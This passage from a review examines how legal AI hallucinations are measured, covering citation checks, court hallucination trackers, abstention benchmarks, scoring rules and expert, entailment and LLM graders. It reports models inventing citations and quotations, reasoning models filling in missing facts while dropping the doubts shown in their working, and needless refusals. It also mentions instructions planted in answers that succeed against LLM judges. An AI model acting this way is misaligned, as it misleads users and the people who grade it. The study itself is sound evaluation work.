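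He does not report the same check for the four other models, but the table supports the same conclusion. The sparse database flagged 386 of their citations, and all but four of these were in the dense one. At least two of the four were invented: article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193, and article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at article 1308. Another, article 210 of the Labour Code, is real, but no court decision in the collection had cited it.

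The last one, article 261 of the Labour Code, remains unexplained. The code runs to article 265, but the register has no text for article 261 in any edition. Ovcharov thinks the legislature probably repealed it, though the register could also be incomplete.

The dense database also has errors. A program extracted its entries from court decisions, and some entries are for provisions that do not exist, such as constitutional articles numbered above 161, the last article in the constitution. An invented citation could match one of these by accident, so the true number of invented citations may be slightly higher. Nobody can repeat the first half of the comparison exactly, because the update overwrote the sparse database.

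### What an existence check cannot detect

An existence check only looks up the cited reference in a list, without using the text of the provision, the answer or the question. It would pass both the market-fee answer that cited section 21 and the reply "25%, under Article 219" about French corporate tax in 2018, because both provisions exist.

Repealed provisions are a particular problem for a database built from court decisions. If courts cited an article for twenty years before the legislature repealed it, those decisions stay in the collection and keep the article on the list. Adding more old decisions makes a repealed article more likely to pass the check. A new article may fail because no court has cited it yet.

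Ovcharov defines two further checks that would address these gaps but has not calculated either. The first tests whether courts have cited the provision in cases similar to the question, so it could reject a correct but unusual citation. The second tests whether the provision was in force on the relevant date, and would need a dated history of every article.

Hicks makes the same distinction for US cases. The Free Law Project's lookup tool searches more than 18 million citations and shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point.

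Invented citations can get into the databases used to check citations. When a judge criticises a lawyer for citing an imaginary case, the judgment often names it, and a program that collects citations from judgments may record it as genuine. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal research service Lexis is adding a notice to such decisions that warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". GPT-5 confirmed *Walters v. Benedict College* by finding a later document that cited it, but the same method could appear to confirm an imaginary case if the agent did not check why the court had mentioned it.

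### Counting cases in court

Court decisions document these errors outside experiments. The best-known count is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. With a few exceptions, it excludes mere allegations. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves.

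Charlotin counts each case once, however many false citations it contains. *Mata v. Avianca*, which led to a $5,000 fine in 2023, is the standard example of invented cases, but the lawyers also misused real ones. Charlotin lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in it. When the court asked about the invented cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

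The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases overall. A few months earlier, Liu and colleagues wrote that such filings were growing steadily, but their chart shows the cumulative total, which cannot fall, and part of their data comes from Charlotin.

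The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some cases are found or added late. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those were decided after mid-May, and the rest are older decisions that Charlotin found or added later. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to notice than a nonexistent case, so the number of errors discovered could fall while the number made stayed the same.

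Lee's count of UK cases rose from 76 on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). His criteria are broader than Charlotin's. He includes suspected and disputed cases, and sometimes more than one entry for the same judgment, so the two lists do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Why the counts are not error rates

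Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of chances to make one. The trackers contain only some of the errors. A false citation gets onto Charlotin's list if somebody notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and he learns of the decision. A case that settles first may never appear. A citation that the lawyer checked and deleted before filing won't appear either, although the model made the same mistake. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is best for the United States because court information is easier to get there, so a comparison between countries would partly measure access to records.

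The number of filings written with AI is even less certain. A study of US state court complaints, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026), found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Suppose a court finds invented citations in 5 of 1,000 complaints. The rate among AI-assisted complaints would be about 0.5% if AI helped write 98% of the 1,000, and 5% if it helped write 10%.

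The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups. In the UK collection, 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares do not establish which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more often, and judges may check their submissions more closely.

Scientific papers are easier to audit because researchers can collect all the references, including the correct ones. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were invented. Dividing 146,932 by 111 million would understate the 2025 rate because the 111 million references come from several years, but a rate for each year can be calculated from the data.

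Nobody has done the same for court filings. US federal courts keep their filings in one central system, which charges by the page, but most cases are in state courts, which have no central collection. Even a complete collection would only show how many false citations people file, which depends on both the model and how carefully people check the citations.

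## When the documents or the question lack the needed facts

A model that has no real case to cite can invent one or respond that it has none. Researchers test which it does by withholding the passage that contains the answer or by leaving a necessary fact out of the question. A fair test also needs matching items with nothing missing, because otherwise a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

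### Removing the passage that holds the answer

Franzone and colleagues built their benchmark, LegalRewardBench, around gaps of this kind. It has 100 questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, and one of the book's 4,876 passages supports the answer to each question. The experts who wrote the questions avoided the wording of that passage, so keyword matching is not enough to find it.

For each question, the models receive ten passages. In the answerable version, one is the supporting passage and the other nine are distractors from elsewhere in the book. In the unanswerable version, all ten are distractors. If the answer is in section 5.7.3, the software excludes distractors from every section beginning with 5.7, so the models can't find the answer in a neighbouring passage. Another chapter might still repeat the rule, but this should be uncommon.

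How often models correctly refuse to answer depends heavily on the distractors. Four open-weight models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, answered from the passages alone. They correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the ten distractors were random, 74.0% when a keyword search picked them, and 73.8% when Nomic, an embedding model, picked them. With the searched distractors, about a quarter of the replies offered an answer based on passages that were on the right topic but did not contain it. A real search step also returns related passages, so the lower figures are the better guide to practice.

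The same models also refused when they should have answered. Given only the supporting passage, they attempted an answer 81.2% of the time. Adding nine distractors from the keyword search reduced this to 75.0%. Related but useless text therefore made the models more likely to refuse when the answer was present, as well as to attempt one when it was absent.

Researchers know what is missing when they delete a passage, but not when an ordinary search fails to find one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to identify these cases. A set of passages counts as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test items. The information need not be true, because the labelling has to work without knowing the right answer. Last year's version of section 12, with its €12,000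 limit, would count as sufficient for the market-fee question, so a sufficiency check can detect that a rule is missing but not that the rule provided has been repealed.

Joren and colleagues also found that models from 2024 gave correct answers to 35–62% of general-knowledge questions when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes it guessed right on a yes/no question or used the passages to supply information missing from its training. Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient passages would lose all of these correct answers. That loss might be acceptable for questions about a rule set, where the user needs a source to check.

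### From answers to preference pairs

To train their scoring models, Franzone and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They used three ways of choosing distractors, each with and without the supporting passage, so every question had six versions. Four models answered each version, for a total of 2,400 answers. Comparing the four answers to each version in pairs gives six comparisons per version, or 3,600 in total.

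If the supporting passage is present, the comparison goes through the four labels in order: answer behaviour, faithfulness, correctness and completeness. The first label on which the answers differ decides the winner. If the passage is absent, only answer behaviour counts, and an abstention beats an attempt. Ties are dropped, which left 1,220 pairs:

| What decides the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer behaviour, passage present | 610 |
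| Answer behaviour, passage absent | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

One pair of answers addresses whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage, the court *may* excuse someone who cannot be impartial. One model answered no, because the passage permits this but does not require it. Another replied that the context was insufficient. The first answer is better because the word "may" settles the question.

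In almost four-fifths of the LegalRewardBench pairs (957 of 1,220), the deciding factor is whether the model should have answered at all. Completeness is the deciding factor in only 3% of all pairs, and in only two of the 156 pairs in the test set. A high score is therefore evidence that a scoring model can judge when a model should abstain, but almost no evidence that it would notice a missing exception.

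### Why answer length biased the scores

A language model can score an answer by how probable it finds the text. The usual score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

score = Σ log p(token)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. Suppose a good answer has 94 tokens, each with a probability of 0.75, and a refusal has 11 tokens, each with a probability of 0.25. The good answer scores 94 × (−0.29), or about −27, and the refusal scores 11 × (−1.39), or about −15. The refusal scores higher even though each of its tokens is much less likely.

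These lengths are realistic. In LegalRewardBench, refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens and the answers paired with them averaged 94 to 104. The refusal would get the better total score in nearly all such pairs, but that result is correct only when the passage is missing.

Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this penalty, and Franzone and colleagues did so when they scored models on LegalRewardBench. But direct preference optimisation, the training method they used, works with totals. A model could also choose correctly in about 610 of the 957 pairs on answer behaviour (64%) by preferring the longer text, without reading the passages.

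To solve this, they had a small model, Ministral-8B, rewrite the short texts at greater length. When the passage was missing, the model replaced the stock refusal with two or three sentences explaining what the documents lacked. When the passage was present, it replaced the unnecessary refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages and drew on general knowledge.

Franzone and colleagues say the rewriting preserves the original failure. That is fair for the longer refusals but not for the pairs with the passage present, which make up half the set. Those pairs originally tested whether a scoring model scores an answer higher than a needless refusal. After rewriting, they test whether it scores a supported answer higher than an unsupported one. This is also useful to know, but the pairs no longer penalise excessive caution.

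### What training changed

The table shows how often Ministral-8B preferred the better answer after training on different sets of pairs. Random choice would score 50%. The "general pairs" come from ContextualJudgeBench, an earlier benchmark that does not cover law.

| Training data | Accuracy on LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
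| General and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 81.8% |
| General and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

The best combination gained 25.6 percentage points. The original legal pairs added nothing to the general ones, so the rewriting helped, not the legal subject matter itself.

Part of the gain may come from how the researchers built the test. They rewrote the test pairs with the same prompts as the training pairs, so the trained model could have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten texts as well as to judge whether the passages supported them. Ministral-8B had also written those texts, but the effect does not depend on a model recognising its own prose, because Gemma 2-2B, from another developer, improved from 61.8% to 81.4%. Gemma could still have learned the same stylistic cues.

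The results on ContextualJudgeBench are more convincing because nobody rewrote its test pairs. When the passages lacked the answer, the untrained Ministral-8B preferred the refusal in only 30% of pairs, compared with 78% after training on the general and rewritten legal pairs. It also improved from 74% to 93% on pairs where the passages did contain the answer, so the training had not simply made it favor refusals. Each of these groups has only about 50 pairs, but the changes are large. On completeness in question answering, the same model improved from 28% to 50%, which is chance level.

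The improvement carried over unevenly to US law. On 500 yes/no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% after training. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on every question where the correct answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions. Much of the gain therefore came from the model no longer answering "yes" to nearly everything. Two larger Qwen models gained less than three percentage points each. Every question came with the relevant statute, so this test does not show whether a model can detect that a statute is missing.

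All these figures measure how well models choose between two finished answers. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the trained models themselves write better answers or abstain more appropriately.

A model can learn to use supplied documents well and still invent quotations when they are missing. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions about Canadian federal statutes. Every training example included the relevant text, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from inventing quotations without it. On 195 test questions with the text supplied, 80% of the trained model's quotations could be traced to the statute. Without the text, it produced 273 quotations, and 83% of them had no traceable source. The untrained model also invented quotations without the statute, but fewer, about 178 compared with the trained model's 227.

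### Questions that leave out a fact

When the question leaves out a fact, such as whether the stallholder sells alcohol, a good reply identifies what is missing.

*Thomson*, which introduces a family of models from Thomson Reuters, includes a test of this ability called Query Sufficiency. It consists of roughly 140 under-specified legal queries, and an LLM judge checks whether the model identifies the facts that are missing, such as the jurisdiction. The score is F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

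F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Suppose a query lacks four needed facts. One model asks for six facts, three of which are needed. Its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 0.75, so its F1 is 0.60 and its F2 is 0.68. A more cautious model asks for two facts, both needed. Its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.50, so its F1 is 0.67 and its F2 is 0.56. The cautious model therefore scores higher on F1 but lower on F2.

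Favouring recall makes sense if an unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds and a missed fact can reverse the answer, but less so for a member of the public who gives up when faced with six questions. *LexPilot* (2026), which tests consultations with laypeople on Chinese civil law, counts both needless questions and premature predictions as failures. The model should ask one specific question about a core legal element if it is missing, and predict the outcome if the user has supplied the essentials.

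LexPilot's judge sorts every reply into one of these two strategies. If a reply contains both a prediction and a question, the judge classifies it by whichever is dominant. Conditional answers don't clearly fit either category. For example, "You are exempt if you register by 31 January and do not sell alcohol" gives a conclusion and identifies the missing fact, but doesn't ask for it.

A refusal can also be inadequate. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) discusses the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating and who does not say where they live. A bad reply states one deadline as if it applied everywhere. Another reply, "I cannot give legal advice about housing law", contains nothing false but still fails one of the paper's five labels. The recommended reply explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction,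 the lease, the date of notice and the forum, so the tenant knows what to find out.

Whichever reply is preferred, the score has to measure whether the model noticed that a fact was missing. GRACE has 334 questions that deliberately leave out a deciding fact, but Xu and colleagues compare the trained model's answers with reference answers mainly by shared words and similarity of meaning. Every word of "The sale is lawful" also appears in "The sale is lawful if the buyer is a permanent resident", although only the second answer shows that the outcome depends on a missing fact. A high overlap score is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed the gap.

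### Where the figures for silent gap-filling come from

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks overstate how useful models are to people without lawyers. Benchmark questions are well organized and include the relevant facts, whereas people representing themselves often leave out facts because they do not know which ones matter. The argument is plausible, but the evidence they cite on omitted facts is weaker than it looks.

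They claim that models silently supply assumed values for omitted facts, and go on to answer, 41.1% of the time. The number comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which studied what happens when developers leave a requirement out of the instructions they write for a model. For example, a developer building a travel assistant may forget to tell it to remind users about visas. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often models assume missing facts.

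The 41.1% is the success rate across 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, none of which involve the law or facts a user has left out. The study's result for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather, is closer to the problem of legal exceptions. The success rate for those was 22.9%.

Lou and Shin also cite *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that training models to reason reduces abstention by an average of 24%. Here the number is right, but it comes from comparing only two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the versions they were built from. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed, and all of these models are now old.

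AbstentionBench tests missing facts directly. One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog, which includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary problems, deleted everything before the final question and kept the originals for comparison. The reasoning models often made up the missing details. Their working included expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between reasoning models' internal signals and their answers. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

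Studies define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. Franzone and colleagues count any reply with a substantive conclusion as an attempt to answer. A conditional answer to the stallholder could be an abstention in the first study and an attempt in the second, so their abstention rates are not comparable.

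The third source, Joren and colleagues, measured how often models abstained with and without retrieved passages. With the passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues offer greater confidence as a possible explanation, whereas Lou and Shin write that models do become more confident as they receive more text that is still insufficient. Some of the fall was appropriate, because some of the passages contained the answer.

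Lou and Shin's own experiment added typing errors and irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law questions but did not remove any facts. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that models sometimes fill gaps in legal questions without saying so, but it does not show how often.

### Scoring that rewards abstention

If a test counts only correct answers, a model should always guess, since a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. To change this, a scoring rule can give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

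p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p). Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The right threshold depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, so it should be higher for a drug dose than for a library's opening hours. Overconfidence also lowers the score. At a threshold of 0.75, a model with 90% confidence in its answers will give them, but if only 60% are right, it loses an average of 0.6 points per question.

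AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy alongside a hallucination rate. It defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions. In effect, it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not know. The following results for three imaginary models on 100 questions show how the measures differ:

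| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 70 / 30 / 0 | 55 / 5 / 40 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| Score with t = 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | −20 | 40 | 80 |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 30% | 8% | 5% |

Model A is more accurate than model B, but B scores higher under both thresholds because it makes far fewer mistakes. Model C is wrong only five times but has the same hallucination rate as A because it never abstains. Under this definition, a model can have a hallucination rate of 100% and still give correct answers. The bottom row shows how far a user can trust an answer.

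Real models can also be more accurate yet less willing to abstain. In AbstentionBench, reasoning training made s1.1 more accurate on answerable problems but worse at abstaining from unanswerable ones. When Joren and colleagues gave models passages that lacked the information needed to answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave fewer correct answers.

Without retraining the model, a developer can withhold answers that score below a threshold. Joren and colleagues calculated the score from the model's own estimate of its confidence and a label for whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. For a given share of questions answered, this raised the proportion of correct answers by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, though on some datasets the label brought no improvement.

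These scoring rules treat every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, which does not suit a question with a missing fact. Suppose one stallholder in ten sells alcohol. A model that answers the question about the market fee with "yes" and the registration deadline, but doesn't mention alcohol, would be right for nine in ten of those who ask. That is enough to justify answering at a threshold of 0.75. But "yes, unless you sell alcohol" is right for all of them. Unless the grader gives the conditional answer full credit, a model scores higher by assuming the common case than by stating the exception.

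## Experts, entailment models and language models as graders

The scoring rules for abstention depend on a grader being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Every kind of grader misjudges some answers, and experts make different mistakes than programs do.

### Experts

Expert grading is slow because the expert has to read the answer, open the sources it cites and compare both with the law. Magesh and colleagues pasted 202 queries by hand into each legal research tool they tested and graded every answer themselves. They note that long answers take much more work, because the grader has to check each proposition and citation separately.

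To test whether the labels (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) were clear enough, a fourth person regraded a random sample of 48 answers that one of three colleagues had already graded. This person had only the written instructions and did not know the earlier labels. The new label matched the original on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%).

Two graders would sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

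κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if both graders assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would produce about 37% agreement. The graders' agreement was 49 percentage points above that level, out of a possible 63.

With only 48 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Kappa also measures the graders' consistency rather than their accuracy. If neither grader opens the link to an overruled case, both give the same wrong grade.

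Experts disagree more when they mark overall quality. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. Averaging the grades of several markers makes them much more reliable. In a 1968 study of 17 US law professors, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of all 17 averaged together was 0.96.

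Some comparisons between models and people are unfair because they measure the models against a majority view, which is steadier than any one person's and so easier to agree with. In one legal research benchmark that Nagl lists, language models agreed with the majority view of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at only 0.64. The models may still be no better than a single attorney.

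Experts also overlook errors they are not looking for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to assess answers about their own papers. Mixtral-8x7B, an old open-weight model, generated the answers from retrieved passages. When the experts commented freely, all ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed the main point. Only one reported an invented citation detail, apparently because the error was in the expert's own name.

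The experts then worked through 34 questions about specific kinds of error, and eight of them reported invented citation details (the paper's text names only five). No group reread the answers without the questions, so a second reading alone might have turned up some of these errors. The experts also found the list tiring. But all ten knew the papers better than anyone, and hardly any of them had thought to check the references. If a study's instructions do not tell graders to open every citation, it may report few false ones only because the graders did not check.

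### Entailment models

An entailment model is far cheaper than an expert and can compare thousands of pairs of texts. But it uses only the two texts in each pair, so it can't detect that a rule has expired or that the answer ignores the question. This is how pasted obligations outscored experts on RePASs. *HalluDetect* (2025), which tests a legal chatbot, uses an entailment-based detector called HHEM 2.1 for comparison. HHEM checks one turn of a conversation at a time, so it could misjudge a reply such as "that applies to you too", whose meaning depends on an earlier message.

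Language models can do the same task with longer texts. Demir and Canbaz tested seven of them on 3,396 claims, giving each model a claim and the full text of the New York appeal court decision that the claim described. The best model reached an accuracy of 0.97. The conditions were favourable because each model received the right document and three-quarters of the claims were faulty. In ordinary use, software has to find the right passage first, and most claims are true, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

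### A checker for cardiology guidelines

In November 2026, Masimov and colleagues published a test under these harder conditions. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines dated 2021 to 2025. Of the questions, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts. GPT-5.4, instructed not to hedge, answered from memory in six or seven sentences.

GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, acted as the verifier and split each answer into individual claims. For each claim about the guidelines, software fetched the five closest passages, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Each refuted claim counted as a flag.

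The study compared four versions of the search, or arms, which all checked the same answers. One arm kept the guidelines' tables whole, and the others split them into smaller pieces, such as single recommendations. Two of the arms with smaller pieces searched only the relevant guideline, or only its relevant section. The researchers ran everything three times:

| Search arm | Passages in index | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision | Confirmed errors found (of 59) |
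|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 525 | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Split tables | 1,035 | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Split tables, right guideline only | 1,035 | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Split tables, right section only | 1,035 | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

The narrowest search did best, but its six-point lead in precision could be due to chance, with about 150 flags per arm. It also used information about which section each question came from, an advantage many users would lack.

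The precision figures come from an audit of all 606 flags by hand:

- 284 (47%) were true hallucinations, meaning that the claim contradicted the guideline.
- 235 (39%) were verifier errors. The claim agreed with the guideline.
- 50 (8%) were differences between sources. Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not directly contradict it.
- 37 (6%) were version mismatches, where the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

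A study that relied on this verifier would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The size of the overcount depends partly on what counts as an error. Someone who asks what the current guideline recommends would consider an answer from an old edition wrong, and counting these version mismatches as errors raises the verifier's precision to 53%.

The audit may also have underestimated the verifier's precision. The team's clinical expert, a practising internist, reviewed only the flags that the researchers had provisionally labelled as true hallucinations, not the 235 they had labelled as verifier errors. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, also refuted 113 of those 235 claims. If all 113 judgments were correct, the verifier's precision would be 66%.

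Many flags were for claims repeated across arms and runs. Merging the repeats leaves 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were true hallucinations. Twenty-five of these (42%) had a wrong number, such as a dose or cut-off. Another 14 (24%) changed the strength or direction of a recommendation, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence, six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients, and six cited part of a guideline for something it does not contain.

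Agreement between the arms was a useful but weak sign that a flag was right:

| Arms that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | True hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| 2 | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| 3 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| 4 | 55 | 31 (56%) |

Even when all four arms flagged a claim, it was a true hallucination only a little more than half the time. The arms shared one verifier, so they could all repeat its mistakes. Accepting only unanimous flags would also have missed 28 of the 59 real errors.

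A single run found between 36% and 41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together found between 71% and 80%. Masimov and colleagues attribute the missed errors to the models' randomness and recommend running the check three times. But each run seems to have started from a new answer by GPT-5.4, so some of the errors may not have been present in every run.

The second judge also rechecked 300 claims that the verifier had accepted. The two models agreed on 74.2% of all 906 claims, with a kappa of 0.505. Flagged claims, the most disputed kind, make up two-thirds of this sample but only about 4% of the claims in the study. If the sample matched the study's proportions, the models would agree on about 95% of claims, but kappa would still be only about 0.48 because two graders who accept nearly everything agree mostly by chance.

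To estimate what the verifier missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. Five were wrong, including two that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the second judge disputed. Corrected for this, the estimated error rate among accepted claims is 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 errors in the 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 that the verifier caught. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the other 89, so an expert with limited time should probably start with the claims on which the two models disagree.

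False flags did further damage because GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake, 15 were wrong after rewriting. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors that the verifier was still flagging at the end, not those it had accepted. The whole project cost $51.82 in model fees, not counting the many hours people spent on the audit.

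### Language models as examiners

An LLM judge can also mark a whole answer at once. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared one with official examiners, using the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

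GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, each wrote a draft. The official committee marked all three. GPT-4o then marked them with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in front of it. In each cell below, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
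| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed every draft, while GPT-4o gave each one at least 85 points. Their scores differed most on legal provisions. GPT-4o gave all three drafts 28 out of 30, but the committee gave them no points because they misapplied provisions, cited some that do not exist or only repeated those in the case file. GPT-4o also gave the best and worst drafts nearly the same score. The committee said GPT-4.1's draft looked legitimate until one read it carefully, so polished writing may have inflated GPT-4o's scores.

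The test covered one case with three drafts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Karp and colleagues do not report how far the examiners agreed with each other. Their summary of the comments is also inconsistent, with one draft faulted for naming a single adjudicator instead of three and another for naming several when the same case required one. But the gap exceeded 50 points on every draft, which is too large to be ordinary disagreement between markers.

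LLM judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to statutory questions that had official answers. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of about 0.74, which is close to the figure for the human graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues. But 10.8% of all the answers were rejected by the judge and accepted by people, while only 0.9% were the reverse. The judge therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, where people put it at 72%, a bias that the kappa doesn't reveal. It rejected some true answers because they were too vague.

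When experts disagree about how serious an omission is, LLM judges may all take the same side. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai examiners and 26 language models gave the same 15 essays marks out of 10. The examiners agreed well except on one question, where some candidates reached the right result without naming the section that contains the decisive exception. The official marking rules do not cover how to mark such essays. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points and the third gave them 1 or 2.

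Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the majority's range and none consistently marked like the third examiner. Only a handful of essays were in dispute, so this is weak evidence about models in general. But anyone who thinks a missing exception should fail an answer could not rely on these models to grade that way, and could not detect the problem by checking whether the models agree with each other.

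How closely a model's grades match those of human markers depends heavily on the marking instructions. Nagl reports that GPT-5's agreement with human markers on German public law scripts rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it received both a sample solution and a marking scheme. On criminal law scripts, it rose from 0.31 to 0.60. These figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large differences in marks more than small ones. However, there were only 16 public law scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. Writing such instructions also takes up some of the expert time that automated grading saves. For one Chinese benchmark, each question and its checklist took about three hours of expert time to write.

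Judges that use checklists can still be manipulated. In another study that Nagl cites, attacks that planted instructions in the answer succeeded 57% of the time against such judges.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites research in which pooling three model judges raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single one. Pooling cancels out mistakes that the models make separately, but it would not have recovered the third Thai examiner's view.

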